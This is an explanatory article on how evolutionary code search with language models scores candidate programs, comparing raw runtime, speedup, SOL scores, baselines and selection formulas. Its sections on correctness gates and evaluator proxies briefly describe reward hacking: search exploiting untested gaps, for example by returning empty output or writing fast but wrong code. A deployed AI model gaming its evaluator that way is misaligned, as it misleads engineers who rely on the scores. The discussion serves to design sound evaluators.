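# Fitness functions for evolutionary code search with language models: raw runtime, speedup and other performance measures

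## How evolutionary code search uses a fitness score

Evolutionary code search improves a computer program through automated trial and selection. A language model, an AI system that writes text and code, rewrites the program. Separate software, called the evaluator, runs each rewrite and gives it a number, called its fitness or score. The model then rewrites the versions with the best scores, and the process repeats. Researchers have used the method to find new mathematical objects, and companies use it on forecasts, warehouse routes and programs that work but run too slowly.

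Genetic programming, the ancestor of this method, predates language models. It altered programs at random within a set of permitted changes, which people had to design by hand for each problem. A language model removes most of this work because it has learned from human code what a sensible change looks like. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used a language model this way in FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system. It found 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, more than anyone had found before, although only four of 140 runs reached that number. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, presented a larger system of the same name. FunSearch rewrote a single Python function of ten to twenty lines and needed on the order of a million samples from a fairly small model.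 AlphaEvolve rewrites whole files, hundreds of lines long and in any programming language, and needs only thousands of samples from a stronger model. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, announced its general release on July 9, 2026.

### The loop

Suppose a company wants to use AlphaEvolve to speed up a program that removes duplicate records from a customer list.

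1. An engineer supplies the existing program and puts marker comments around the part that may change. She also writes the evaluator.
2. AlphaEvolve draws a program from its archive, the store of programs scored so far. This program is the parent. The system adds a few others as inspiration and combines them all with instructions into a prompt.
3. A language model answers with an edit, usually a passage to find and a passage to put in its place. The parent with the edit applied is the candidate.
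4. The evaluator runs the candidate, checks its output and returns a score.
5. The candidate goes into the archive with its score attached, and AlphaEvolve draws the next parent.

The incumbent is the best program in the archive at any moment. FunSearch's language model was not updated during a run, so any progress had to accumulate in the archive. Novikov and colleagues tested how much this accumulation helps by running AlphaEvolve without it, giving the model the same initial program every time. On both mathematical tasks they tried, this version did markedly worse than the full system for the same computing budget.

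The number of programs in a run varies widely. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* lists a default of 100 and a maximum of 100,000. Google Cloud's *Experimentation best practices* recommends starting with about 100 and increasing to thousands for hard problems. Klarna, a payments company, tried nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks.

According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, the service supplies the language models, the archive and the software that builds the prompts, and the customer is responsible for the evaluator. The evaluator runs on the customer's own machines and returns only scores and optional notes, so the service has no measurement of its own to check the scores against.

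### Scoring one small program

The company's original program compares each record with every record it has kept so far. The evaluator times it on a test list of 10,000 records, called the workload. The program takes 40 milliseconds, which is its runtime. Candidate A skips the full comparison whenever two records differ in length, and takes 32 milliseconds. Candidate B computes a short numerical fingerprint for each record and compares those, which reduces the runtime to 20 milliseconds.

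Runtime is an absolute measure because it depends on the candidate, the workload and the machine, but not on any other program. Speedup is a relative measure, calculated by dividing the runtime of the original program, the baseline, by the candidate's runtime. A therefore has a speedup of 40/32 = 1.25 and B a speedup of 40/20 = 2. AlphaEvolve always maximizes the score, so an engineer who prefers runtime has to negate it, as Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* recommends. B then scores −20 and the original −40.

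A candidate C that immediately returns an empty list is useless, but it finishes in 0.01 milliseconds, for a speedup of 4,000. If the evaluator only added points for correct output to the speedup, C would still win by a wide margin. A correctness gate prevents this by giving a wrong program a failing score however fast it runs. FunSearch discards programs that produce invalid output or exceed their time and memory limits. In Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, the evaluator returns a large negative number, such as −10,000 or −100,000, when a candidate fails the initial validation tests. If the score is a negated runtime in milliseconds, −10,000 may not be low enough, because a correct program that takes twelve seconds would score −12,000 and rank below a broken one.

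A gate also catches only the errors that its tests reveal. When AlphaEvolve worked on the compiler-generated code for FlashAttention, a routine at the core of many language models, Novikov and colleagues compared each candidate's output with that of the unmodified code on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final candidate was correct for all inputs. In another project, they avoided the problem by letting AlphaEvolve change only how a matrix multiplication was divided into blocks, which affects the speed but not the mathematical operation.

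### Choosing the parents

Once the scores are in the archive, the system uses them to pick parents, decide which programs to keep, and inform the language model through the prompt. These uses do not all depend on the same property of the score.

Rank-based selection orders programs by score and chooses among them using only their positions. *Fitness Uniform Optimization* (Hutter and Legg) describes several such rules from the older literature, including truncation selection, which breeds only from a top fraction of the population, and tournament selection, which takes the best of a small group. One of the selection rules in *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025), an open-source system from Sakana AI, gives the program at rank r a chance proportional to 1/r^α. With α = 0, every program has the same chance, and as α grows, the rule approaches always choosing the top-ranked program.

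Score-weighted selection uses the scores themselves, so the size of the gaps between them matters. FunSearch chooses a program with probability proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the program's score and T is a setting called the temperature. The ratio of two programs' probabilities is exp(gap/T), so at a given temperature it depends only on the gap between their scores. Lowering the temperature increases the effect of a given gap.

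The table applies both rules to the three correct programs, with negated runtime as the score. The last column repeats the score-weighted calculation for a slower version of B that takes 30 milliseconds.

| Program | Runtime | Rank-based, α = 1 | Score-weighted, T = 10 | Score-weighted, if B took 30 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 20 ms | 55% | 70% | 46% |
| A | 32 ms | 27% | 21% | 37% |
| Original | 40 ms | 18% | 9% | 17% |

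Under the rank-based rule, B's chance is 55% in both cases because it ranks first in both. Under the score-weighted rule, the ratio of B's chance to A's falls from more than 3:1 to about 5:4. A change of scale, such as from milliseconds to speedup, can therefore alter the choice of parents under score-weighted selection even when the programs stay in the same order.

Real systems use more complicated versions of both rules. FunSearch applies its formula to groups of programs that have the same scores on every input, then favours shorter programs within the chosen group. This works well when the score is a count, such as the number of points in a set, but two raw runtimes are hardly ever identical, so nearly every program would form its own group. FunSearch also lowers the temperature as programs accumulate, then resets it, so the same gap in scores affects selection more at some times than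 at others.

ShinkaEvolve also has a score-weighted rule for choosing parents, which limits the influence of a gap in scores. The rule passes each program's distance from the median score through an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. A program at the median gets a weight of 0.5, so no program can get more than twice that. The rule then divides the weight by one plus the number of candidates the program has already produced, so a high-scoring program becomes less likely to be chosen after a few turns as parent.

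The standard argument against always breeding from the best program, given by Hutter and Legg, is that too strong a preference for high scores fills the population with near-copies of one good program and eliminates weaker programs that might have led to a better one. Lange and colleagues observed something similar. Always choosing the top program gave quick gains and then stalled, while the weighted rule kept improving. Always starting from the initial program did worst. The experiment does not settle whether ranks or gaps are the better guide, because the weighted rule also favoured less-used parents and the only rank-based rule tested was the extreme one of taking the best. The plotted task was also a geometric one, packing circles into a square, where the score is exact.

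All these rules need scores that differ. Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* warns that a coarse score, such as matches won in a tournament, leaves many candidates tied and stalls the choice of parents. Romera-Paredes and colleagues likewise found FunSearch best suited to problems with a graded score rather than a yes-or-no one. Runtime easily meets this requirement but has the opposite problem, because two equally fast programs will nearly always get different scores.

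### Keeping and discarding programs

FunSearch divides its archive into islands, populations that develop separately. Every four hours it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each with the top program of a surviving island. This step uses only the ranking of the scores, although the size of the gaps between them does affect how FunSearch picks parents. If the cut falls between an island whose best program takes 20.0 milliseconds and one whose best takes 20.1, the slower island is emptied, just as it would be if the gap were ten milliseconds. Because each island is judged by a single program, one measurement that is too fast by chance can keep a whole island from being emptied.

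AlphaEvolve combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best program of each kind as well as the best overall. According to Google Cloud, the archive in the commercial version keeps the best program for every metric that the evaluator returns. If the evaluator returns memory use as well as runtime, the archive therefore keeps the program that uses the least memory, even if it is slow. Tracking other metrics can also help with speed. Novikov and colleagues found that optimising several metrics often improved the result on the one they cared about, perhaps because programs that excel in different ways give the model more varied examples.

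### The score as text in the prompt

A FunSearch prompt normally contains two earlier programs, with the lower-scoring one labelled version 0 and the higher-scoring one version 1, followed by an empty version 2 for the model to complete. The labels give only the order of the programs. AlphaEvolve can print the scores themselves above each program. In an image-recognition example from Novikov and colleagues, an earlier program has an accuracy of 0.796 and the current one 0.862. ShinkaEvolve also includes performance figures in its prompt.

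Google Cloud cautions that a model reading scores as text may attach little significance to the difference between 1e-7 and 1e-8, even though the first is ten times the second. It suggests rescaling scores to a range such as 0 to 100, but cites no experiment to support this advice. The evaluator can also send written feedback. Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* lists logs and failure details among the material for later prompts, and one sample note in the API reference reports a 3% slowdown on a large dataset. An engineer can therefore have AlphaEvolve select programs by runtime in milliseconds while also giving the model a percentage to read.

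ShinkaEvolve also uses the score to divide work among several language models, gradually shifting it towards those whose candidates improve the most. It measures improvement as the candidate's gain over its parent or the initial program, whichever scored higher, and counts a loss as zero. The system therefore uses a relative measure internally even if the engineer has chosen an absolute one as the fitness.

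### What the evaluator returns and what its user wants

The search optimises the number that the evaluator returns, which may differ from what the engineer wants. Suppose the company's everyday lists hold fifty records rather than 10,000. Computing fingerprints for so few records may take more time than it saves. Candidate B would then slow the company down, even though its score of −20 was measured correctly. The runtime on the long list was a proxy, meaning a quantity measured in place of the one the engineer cares about.

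Google Cloud describes the same danger in a game-playing program. Points scored within a match can serve as a tie-breaker between programs that win equally often, but if the points carry too much weight, the search will favor programs that collect points at the expense of wins. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* says more generally that the search will exploit whatever the evaluator fails to measure, for instance by producing fast code with errors that the tests miss. This is called reward hacking. A score can also mislead without reward hacking, as Candidate B shows.

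The engineer also has to choose between returning the negated runtime, −20, and the speedup, 2. Both come from the same timing, and with one workload and a fixed baseline they rank any set of programs in the same order. Novikov and colleagues set AlphaEvolve to minimise the runtime of a matrix-multiplication routine and reported the result as an average speedup of 23%, as if the two measures were interchangeable. It is much less clear that searches using the two scores would arrive at the same program when there are several workloads to combine, the baseline may change, or the selection rule depends on the size of the gaps between scores.

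## Raw runtime, speedup or distance from a hardware limit

Suppose an evaluator uses one workload and a stored baseline time of 100 milliseconds. A candidate that runs in T milliseconds then has a speedup of 100/T, which rises whenever T falls. Scoring by speedup instead of runtime therefore changes the distances between candidates' scores but not the candidates' ranking.

A selection rule that uses only the order of the scores therefore makes the same choices under raw runtime and speedup. Under such a rule, two searches that start from the same program, make the same random draws and show the model the same prompts would produce the same programs, even if one scored them in milliseconds and the other in speedup. This holds for ShinkaEvolve's rank-based rule, for FunSearch's emptying of weak islands, and for the engineer's choice of the best-scoring program at the end of any search.

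*ParEVO* (Yang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes parallel programs, which split their work among many processor cores, and uses only the order of their fitness scores to decide which to keep. A program that fails to compile or fails a test gets a fitness of 0, and a correct one gets 1/(T + ε), where T is the runtime and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Each generation keeps the three programs with the highest fitness and five more from a grid that groups programs by their length and by how much their text differs from the rest. A new program replaces the one in its grid cell only if its fitness is strictly higher. Using speedup or negated runtime would have kept the same programs, provided the score for failure also changed, because 0 is the worst possible value of 1/(T + ε) but the best possible value of −T.

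ParEVO's fitness is an absolute measure because it involves no baseline. If T is in seconds and ε is ignored, it equals the speedup over a hypothetical one-second program, so differences in fitness are proportional to differences in speedup. When a search uses the size of differences between scores, it is affected by how the score varies with runtime, whether or not the formula includes a baseline.

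### The hardware limit and the SOL score

Neither runtime nor speedup shows how much faster a program could still become. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the chip maker NVIDIA, addresses this. It contains 235 problems in speeding up GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out an AI model's arithmetic on a graphics chip. SOL stands for "speed of light", NVIDIA's term for the fastest the hardware could do the work.

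The calculation of this limit needs two times. One is the number of arithmetic operations divided by the chip's peak rate of arithmetic. The other is the number of bytes to move divided by the peak memory bandwidth. A chip can compute and move data at once, so the limit is the longer of the two:

T_SOL = max(operations / peak operations per second, bytes / peak bytes per second)

One problem in the benchmark multiplies two matrices and adds the result to another array. It moves about 126 megabytes and performs about 54 billion operations, or about 427 per byte. At the chip's 8 terabytes per second, moving the data would take about 0.016 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes longer, about 0.06 milliseconds, so it sets the minimum runtime.

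The SOL score places a candidate between this limit and a baseline. Write B for the baseline time, L for the limit and T for the candidate's runtime. The baseline leaves room for a saving of B − L, and the candidate still has T − L of it to go. The fraction x = (T − L)/(B − L) is therefore 1 at the baseline and 0 at the limit. The score is 1/(1 + x), which works out as:

SOL score = (B − L) / ((T − L) + (B − L))

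A candidate that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one at the limit scores 1. The score approaches 0 as programs get slower, and an incorrect kernel scores 0. With a baseline of 100 milliseconds and a limit of 10, a candidate that runs in 50 milliseconds scores 90/(40 + 90) = 0.69. Candidates at 25 and 20 milliseconds score 0.86 and 0.90.

Despite its name, the SOL score depends heavily on the baseline. When the baseline and candidate are both far above the limit, L has little effect and the score is close to speedup/(1 + speedup). A kernel that runs ten times as fast as its baseline but still takes ten times as long as the hardware limit scores 0.92. T/L measures the distance from the limit directly, and is 5, 2.5 and 2 for the three candidates.

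Lin and colleagues ran an AI optimiser on all the problems and compared each kernel's distance from the hardware limit with its speedup over PyTorch, the library used for the reference programs. The two were almost uncorrelated, with r = 0.10 on logarithmic scales. Some kernels were ten times faster than PyTorch but still more than ten times slower than the limit.

This result is compatible with the argument about order because the correlation is measured across problems. On a single workload, speedup multiplied by distance always equals B/L. In the example, 2 × 5, 4 × 2.5 and 5 × 2 all equal 10, and on logarithmic scales the correlation is exactly −1. PyTorch is close to the limit on some problems and far from it on others, so a speedup of 3 can be nearly the maximum on one problem and well below it on another. This difference matters when comparing results across problems or deciding whether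 to continue a search, but it gives no reason to prefer a different candidate on any one problem.

Lin and colleagues also compared both measures with the share of the available saving that each kernel had achieved. The SOL score correlated with this share at r = 0.98 and speedup at 0.81. The higher correlation is weak evidence for the SOL score. These plots place PyTorch at 0.5, and with PyTorch as the baseline the score equals 1/(2 − share), so a high correlation was almost guaranteed. The paper also reports that kernels with a speedup of 3 had achieved anywhere from under 0.2 to over 0.8 of the saving. Under the paper's own definition, this range is impossible for a single workload, because a program three times as fast as the reference has achieved at least two thirds of any possible saving.

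The limit can be wrong in either direction. NVIDIA's tool derives it from the shapes of the arrays, not their values. If an array consists mostly of zeros or repeats, a program may be able to skip work the tool counted. The tool also counts the operations of the reference program, so a different algorithm that needs fewer operations could in principle beat the limit. This is a serious restriction outside GPU kernels. For the program that removes duplicate records, a limit based on comparing every pair would no longer have applied once a candidate used fingerprints instead.

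A limit can also be impossible to reach, because chips slow down when they get hot or hit a power cap, and because a simple calculation assumes that fetched data stays on the chip for as long as it is needed. NVIDIA's tool can correct for limited on-chip memory but not for heat. If the fastest achievable time in the example were 15 milliseconds rather than 10, no program could score above 0.95. Lin and colleagues treat a time below the limit as a reason to inspect both the limit and the program.

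An error in the hardware limit L doesn't change how candidates rank on one workload, as long as L stays below all their runtimes. It does more harm when an engineer uses L to decide when to stop, because they may keep running a search that can't find faster code.

### How the scale changes the gaps

The example gives four ways to score the same programs.

| Runtime | Negated runtime | Speedup | Natural logarithm of speedup | SOL score |
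|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms (baseline) | −100 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 50 ms | −50 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 25 ms | −25 | 4 | 1.39 | 0.86 |
| 20 ms | −20 | 5 | 1.61 | 0.90 |

In milliseconds, the step from 100 to 50 is ten times as large as the step from 25 to 20. In speedup, those two steps are equal, and the step from 50 to 25 is the largest. The logarithm of the speedup rises by the same amount for equal percentage savings, so each halving of the runtime adds 0.69. The SOL score is closest to the logarithm here, rising by 0.19, 0.16 and 0.04 over the three steps.

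Google Cloud asks for a score that rises linearly or monotonically with real improvement, but a linear score and a nonlinear monotonic one can produce different searches when selection is weighted by score. The next table shows FunSearch's score-weighted rule, a softmax, applied to the three candidates. The middle column uses a temperature of 1 for every scale. In the last column, the temperature is one third of the score gap between the fastest and slowest candidates on that scale, so each scale has the same overall spread. Percentages are rounded.

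| Score | Chance of the 20, 25 and 50 ms programs at temperature 1 | Chance with matched temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Negated runtime | 99%, 1%, 0% | 60%, 37%, 3% (temperature 10) |
| Speedup | 71%, 26%, 4% | 71%, 26%, 4% (temperature 1) |
| Logarithm of speedup | 45%, 36%, 18% | 65%, 31%, 3% (temperature 0.31) |
| SOL score | 36%, 35%, 29% | 63%, 34%, 3% (temperature 0.069) |

Most of the difference comes from the unit. With a temperature tuned for speedup, a search that switches to milliseconds almost always picks the leader, while one that switches to the SOL score picks nearly at random. Once the temperature fits each measure's scale, the leader's chance of being picked varies only between 60% and 71%.

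However, a temperature that fits at one stage of a run may not fit at another. Suppose two candidates each cut their parent's runtime by 20%, one early in the run, from 100 to 80 milliseconds, and the other much later, from 20 to 16. With negated runtime and a temperature of 10, the odds of selecting the candidate over its parent are about 7 to 1 for the early improvement and only 1.5 to 1 for the later one. With speedup and a temperature of 1, they are 1.3 to 1 for the early improvement and 3.5 to 1 for the later one. The logarithm gives about 2 to 1 for both.

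A search on raw milliseconds therefore favors faster programs less strongly as the programs get faster, while a search on speedup increasingly concentrates on the leader. It is unclear which is better. Concentrating on the leader is reasonable late in a run, but it also produces the near-copies that Hutter and Legg warned about. The logarithm at least keeps selection pressure constant, so the engineer can change it deliberately through the temperature.

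### Selection formulas in existing systems

*AdaEvolve* (2026) presents a system of the same name that adjusts its selection based on its recent progress. Its formulas and those of FunSearch, ShinkaEvolve and ParEVO cover most of the ways selection can use a score.

| System and rule | Formula | What it takes from the score |
|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve, rank-based | chance proportional to 1/rank^α | order |
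| ParEVO | top three, plus the best in each of five cells | order |
| FunSearch | chance proportional to exp(score/temperature) | raw value |
| ShinkaEvolve, weighted | chance proportional to σ(λ × (score − median)) / (1 + offspring) | distance from the population's median |
| AdaEvolve, exploitation | chance proportional to score | raw value |
| AdaEvolve, exploration | equal chances | nothing |

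Romera-Paredes and colleagues set FunSearch's temperature to T₀ × (1 − (n mod N)/N), where n is the number of programs on the island and T₀ and N are settings. In each cycle the temperature falls from T₀ to almost zero and the preference for high scores gets stronger, so the choice of unit matters somewhat less. But the preference is never weaker than at the start of a cycle. With runtimes in milliseconds and T₀ = 1, the leader in the example would already have a 99% chance of being selected at that point.

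In ShinkaEvolve's weighted rule, σ is the S-shaped function and λ sets how steep it is. Because the rule subtracts the median, adding a constant to every score doesn't change the weights, but changing the unit does. With λ = 1 and no offspring yet, the three candidates get weights of 0.99, 0.50 and almost 0 when scored in milliseconds, and 0.73, 0.50 and 0.12 when scored by speedup. With the SOL score, the weights are nearly equal, at 0.51, 0.50 and 0.46. Scoring programs between 0 and 1 would therefore require a much larger λ to separate them.

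The unit also affects how ShinkaEvolve divides work among its language models. A model receives a reward of exp(gain) − 1 for each improvement. Lange and colleagues chose the exponential to favour bold changes over small, safe ones, and they normalise the rewards afterwards to make the method independent of the fitness scale. The published formula does not fully achieve this. If fitness is speedup over a 100-millisecond baseline, going from 100 to 50 milliseconds and going from 25 to 20 are both gains of 1 and receive the same reward. If fitness is measured in milliseconds, the gains are 50 and 5, and the first reward is more than 10¹⁹ times the second. Dividing both rewards by the same number afterwards does not change that ratio.

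AdaEvolve switches at random between two modes. In exploration, every program on the island is equally likely to become a parent. In exploitation, a program's chance is proportional to its score, so speedups of 5, 4 and 2 give chances of 45%, 36% and 18%. A softmax on the logarithm of speedup at temperature 1 gives the same chances, because exp(ln s) = s. If the scores are instead negated runtimes of −20, −25 and −50, the same formula gives the slowest program the highest chance, 53%. Negating runtime is sound advice for AlphaEvolve, but a system with proportional selection needs a positive score instead.

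*AdaEvolve* balances exploration and exploitation using a measure of progress. For each candidate, it divides the gain over the island's best program by that program's score and counts negative values as zero. It keeps a running average of the squares of these values. While the average is high, it exploits more, and as the average decays, the chance of exploration rises towards 70%.

Dividing by the best score makes progress independent of the unit. For speedup, it also makes progress independent of the baseline, since changing the baseline multiplies every speedup by the same number. The division again requires positive scores. With negated runtime, an improvement from −100 to −50 gives 50/(−100) = −0.5, which counts as no progress, while a slowdown from −100 to −200 gives (−100)/(−100) = +1. The printed formula does not guard against this, though an implementation could.

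Even among positive scores, the choice of score affects what counts as progress. When the running average of squared progress is at or below 0.12 on every island, AdaEvolve prompts a language model for new strategies, and at 0.02 it starts a new island. The paper uses these two thresholds on all its problems. Suppose the best program in the example runs in 20 milliseconds and a candidate reaches the hardware limit of 10. The speedup doubles from 5 to 10, so progress is 1. The SOL score rises from 0.90 to 1, so progress is 0.11 and its square is 0.012. That is too small to lift the average above either threshold, so the best improvement still possible would count as stagnation under these settings.

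Measuring progress relative to an island's own best score has another drawback, which the paper calls "poor island bias". An island that goes from 1 to 1.5 improves by 50%, while one that goes from 100 to 110 improves by only 10%, so a system that allocated its budget on this basis would favour the weaker island. To allocate its budget, AdaEvolve therefore divides each gain by the best score on any island, which gives 0.005 for the weaker island and 0.1 for the stronger one.

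The experiments support the adaptive approach in general more than this particular correction. Replacing the adaptive island choice with a simple rotation lowered the average result from 2.629 to 2.618 on a circle-packing task and from 0.718 to 0.619 on a signal-processing task, over three runs each. No run combined the adaptive choice with each island's own best as the divisor. Neither task was scored on speed.

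In the same experiments, a version with fixed odds of 30% exploration and 70% exploitation also did worse, at 2.591 and 0.681. These are the default odds in OpenEvolve, an open-source system that closely follows AlphaEvolve. *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (Yoo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) takes its default selection method from OpenEvolve and admits a candidate to the archive only if it beats the best program in its niche, a group of similar programs. That comparison uses only the order of the scores. OpenEvolve lets users replace the rules for admitting, removing and migrating programs, so the effect of changing the scores' scale can depend on the configuration as well as the system.

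### Adding speed to other goals

The argument about order holds only when the score depends on runtime alone. If the evaluator adds anything else to the score, even rank-based selection can result in different choices.

Suppose the engineer also cares about memory and decides that saving one millisecond is worth ten megabytes. With runtime T in milliseconds and memory M in megabytes, her score is −T − M/10. If she uses speedup instead, the first millisecond saved from the baseline of 100 adds about 0.01, so her score is speedup − M/1000. Near the baseline, the two formulas trade time against memory at about the same rate. Suppose the search then finds one program that takes 25 milliseconds and 100 megabytes, and another that takes 20 milliseconds and 200 megabytes. The first formula gives −35 and −40, so the slower, smaller program scores higher. The second gives 3.9 and 4.8, so the faster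 program scores higher. The rankings differ because the five milliseconds between the programs are worth 50 megabytes in the first formula and 1,000 in the second.

Google Cloud recommends rescaling each measure to a comparable range before adding them with weights. This puts the measures in common units, but runtime and speedup still give different scores. If the range from the baseline to the fastest program is rescaled to 0 to 1, the program that runs in 25 milliseconds gets 0.94 on the runtime scale and 0.75 on the speedup scale. The engineer has to decide what she would give up for an improvement of a millisecond, or of a percentage, at the speeds she expects to reach.

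Google Cloud also prefers sums to ratios such as accuracy divided by the product of latency and memory, because it considers ratios numerically unstable. They become unstable when the denominator is close to zero. The warning also applies to speedup, which divides by a measured time. In the running example, a faulty timing of 0.01 milliseconds gives a speedup of 10,000, while the negated runtime can never exceed 0.

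Ratios have one advantage over sums, because changing from milliseconds to seconds, or from one stored baseline to another, multiplies every program's ratio by the same number and doesn't change the ranking. Taking the logarithm keeps this advantage and turns the ratio into the sum log accuracy − log latency − log memory. It also compresses extreme values, so the faulty timing would add about 7.6 to the 20-millisecond program's score instead of multiplying it by 2,000.

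Another solution is to return speed and memory as separate scores. Google Cloud's service then maintains a Pareto frontier, the set of programs for which no other program is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The frontier depends only on how programs rank on each measure, so it is the same whether speed is given in milliseconds or as speedup. Google Cloud advises against using more than five measures, because almost every program is then best at some combination of them and the search lacks direction. The engineer can also set a memory limit, penalise programs that exceed it, and let the search optimise speed alone.

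### Thresholds, buckets and percentiles

A score can also deliberately ignore small differences. KernelBench, a widely used test of AI-written GPU kernels, measures the share of kernels that are correct and more than p times as fast as PyTorch. If this rule were used as a fitness function with p = 3, the 25 and 20 millisecond programs would both score 1 and the 50 millisecond program would score 0. An evaluator could also use several thresholds, such as one point for a speedup of at least 1.5, two for at least 3 and three for at least 6. The 25 and 20 millisecond programs would again tie.

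With a stored baseline, any of these thresholds can be converted exactly to milliseconds, so the choice of scale matters only if it changes where the engineer puts the boundaries. Evenly spaced boundaries fall in different places on the two scales. If buckets are ten milliseconds wide, going from 100 to 50 milliseconds crosses five boundaries, while going from 25 to 20 may cross none. If buckets are one unit of speedup wide, each of these improvements crosses one boundary. Every program between 100 milliseconds and just over 50 is then in the same bucket, so a search that begins with gains of 10% or 20% would get no credit for them.

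The best evidence on such scores comes from reinforcement learning, which uses a reward to update the language model instead of selecting programs for its next prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained models to write fast solutions to programming-contest problems. They counted a correct solution as successful at p50 if it was no slower than the median human solution, and at p30 if it was among the fastest 30%.

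Adding a reward for lower average runtime to the usual reward for correctness had little effect. The success rate at p30 rose by only 0.6 percentage points, and changing how runtime was mapped to the reward range did not help. With better tests and more reliable timing, a reward based on raw duration raised the p50 score by 15%, but correctness fell by 2 to 4%.

Chambon and colleagues then tried many rewards built from time limits, thresholds and percentile ranks. One kind ranked each program against the human solutions to the same problem and gave credit only if the program was correct and fast enough. A percentile rank depends only on order, so it is the same for runtimes and speedups. The difference in rank between two programs depends on how many human solutions fall between them. If half of the human solutions take between 20 and 25 milliseconds, cutting a program's runtime from 25 to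 20 milliseconds improves its rank by 50 percentile points.

Compared with training on correctness alone, the strongest configurations raised the p50 success rate of a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, from 18.0% to 31.3%. For the larger CWM 32B, the p30 rate rose from 13.7% to 30.9%. Correctness stayed about the same for both. These gains are much larger than those from raw duration, but they cannot all be attributed to the reward because the full method also changed the training algorithm.

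Before training, Chambon and colleagues simulated how each reward would respond to solutions of increasing quality. When they then trained the small model, rewards that rose consistently with quality tended to give better results at p30, with a rank correlation of 0.79. How closely the reward followed a straight line predicted results about equally well, at 0.83. The experiment therefore supports a score that ranks programs in the right order, but it doesn't show that spacing the scores evenly adds any benefit.

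These findings may apply only partly to evolutionary search. A training algorithm that compares a handful of solutions to the same problem gets no signal when a threshold gives them all the same reward. Evolutionary search can keep building on the good programs in its archive until the model writes one that crosses the next threshold. Percentile ranks also require a collection of existing solutions, which is available for programming contest problems but not to a company with a single slow program.

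Adding rewards together has also caused trouble in this field. Chambon and colleagues cite Afterburner, an earlier system that added rewards for format, correctness and efficiency. Its programs became more efficient overall, but the share slower than every human solution rose from 0.33% to 7.33%. A correctness gate would not have prevented this, because a slow program can be correct.

### The number in the prompt

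Even if selection uses only ranks, a language model that reads the score can respond differently to a runtime, a speedup or a distance from a hardware limit. The model can't tell from a runtime of 20 milliseconds how fast the program was at the start. A speedup of 5 means that the program started out five times slower, but the model might take it as a sign that the work is nearly finished. A distance of 2 from the hardware limit means that the program could at best become twice as fast, so the model might try small refinements rather than a new algorithm. That would be a mistake if the limit was calculated from the old algorithm's operation count.

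The scale could matter more in systems that let the model direct the search. Yoo and colleagues give their model a summary of recent strategies and results, and it decides whether progress has stalled and whether to change course. This removes the need for fixed thresholds like AdaEvolve's, but a model could interpret a rise from 4 to 5 as a breakthrough and the same improvement, printed as a rise from 0.86 to 0.90, as a sign that the search is stalling. Yoo and colleagues did not test this. Until someone does, a simple precaution is to print the runtime, the baseline and any credible limit together, so that the model can calculate the other measures.

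## Choosing the baseline and keeping it comparable

A program with a speedup of 1.2 takes five sixths as long as its baseline. Suppose the original program runs in 100 milliseconds, an expert's hand-tuned version in 40 and a library routine in 25. The search has already found a program that runs in 24 milliseconds and is now rewriting a parent that runs in 30. The table shows the runtime a new candidate needs to score 1.2 against each of these five baselines.

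| Baseline | Its runtime | Runtime that scores 1.2 | What a score of 1.2 means | What the score rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 100 ms | 83 ms | The company saves a sixth of its present runtime | Any saving, including easy repairs |
| Expert's version | 40 ms | 33 ms | The search has beaten careful manual work | Ideas the expert missed |
| Tuned library | 25 ms | 21 ms | New code is faster than code the company could simply install | Fitting the code to this particular task |
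| Parent | 30 ms | 25 ms | The latest edit helped | Large single steps, from any starting point |
| Current best | 24 ms | 20 ms | The search has a new leader | New records only |

A candidate that takes 25 milliseconds is four times as fast as the original, as fast as the library and slightly slower than the current best.

The original, the expert's version and the library stay the same throughout a run, so the choice between them doesn't affect the ranking on one workload, but it can affect score-weighted selection. With the original as the baseline, FunSearch's rule at temperature 1 gave the programs at 20, 25 and 50 milliseconds chances of selection of 71%, 26% and 4%. With the library as the baseline, their speedups are a quarter as large, and the chances become 44%, 35% and 21%. The parent and the current best change during the run, so using either as the baseline can also alter the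 ranking.

### The original program, an expert's version and a library

The original program is the right baseline for measuring how much time a search has saved. It is less useful for judging how good the result is, because a slow original is easy to beat. *Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee et al., 2026) describes KernelSeek, a system from Snowflake and Carnegie Mellon University that speeds up GPU kernels. Its fitness is the speedup over the starting program on each workload, or zero if any output is wrong. In one test, KernelSeek started with a kernel that ran at 0.009 times the speed of FlashAttention-3, an expert-written kernel for the same task, and finished with one that ran at 1.13 times its speed. The final kernel was more than a hundred times as fast as the first, but only 13% faster than the experts' version.

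A drawback of a strong baseline is that large speedups early in a search add little to the score. With FlashAttention-3 as the baseline, doubling the speed of that first kernel raises the score from 0.009 to 0.018, so score-weighted selection at temperature 1 would hardly favour the faster program.

Oliaro and colleagues also compared their final kernel for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips with three increasingly strong baselines. They report geometric means, so a doubling on one workload cancels a halving on another.

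| Baseline | Mean speedup | Workloads where the new kernel was at least as fast (of 124) |
|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-4 | 1.46 | 98 |
| Fastest open-source kernel for each workload | 1.39 | 94 |
| Fastest available kernel for each workload, including NVIDIA's cuDNN library | 1.07 | 63 |

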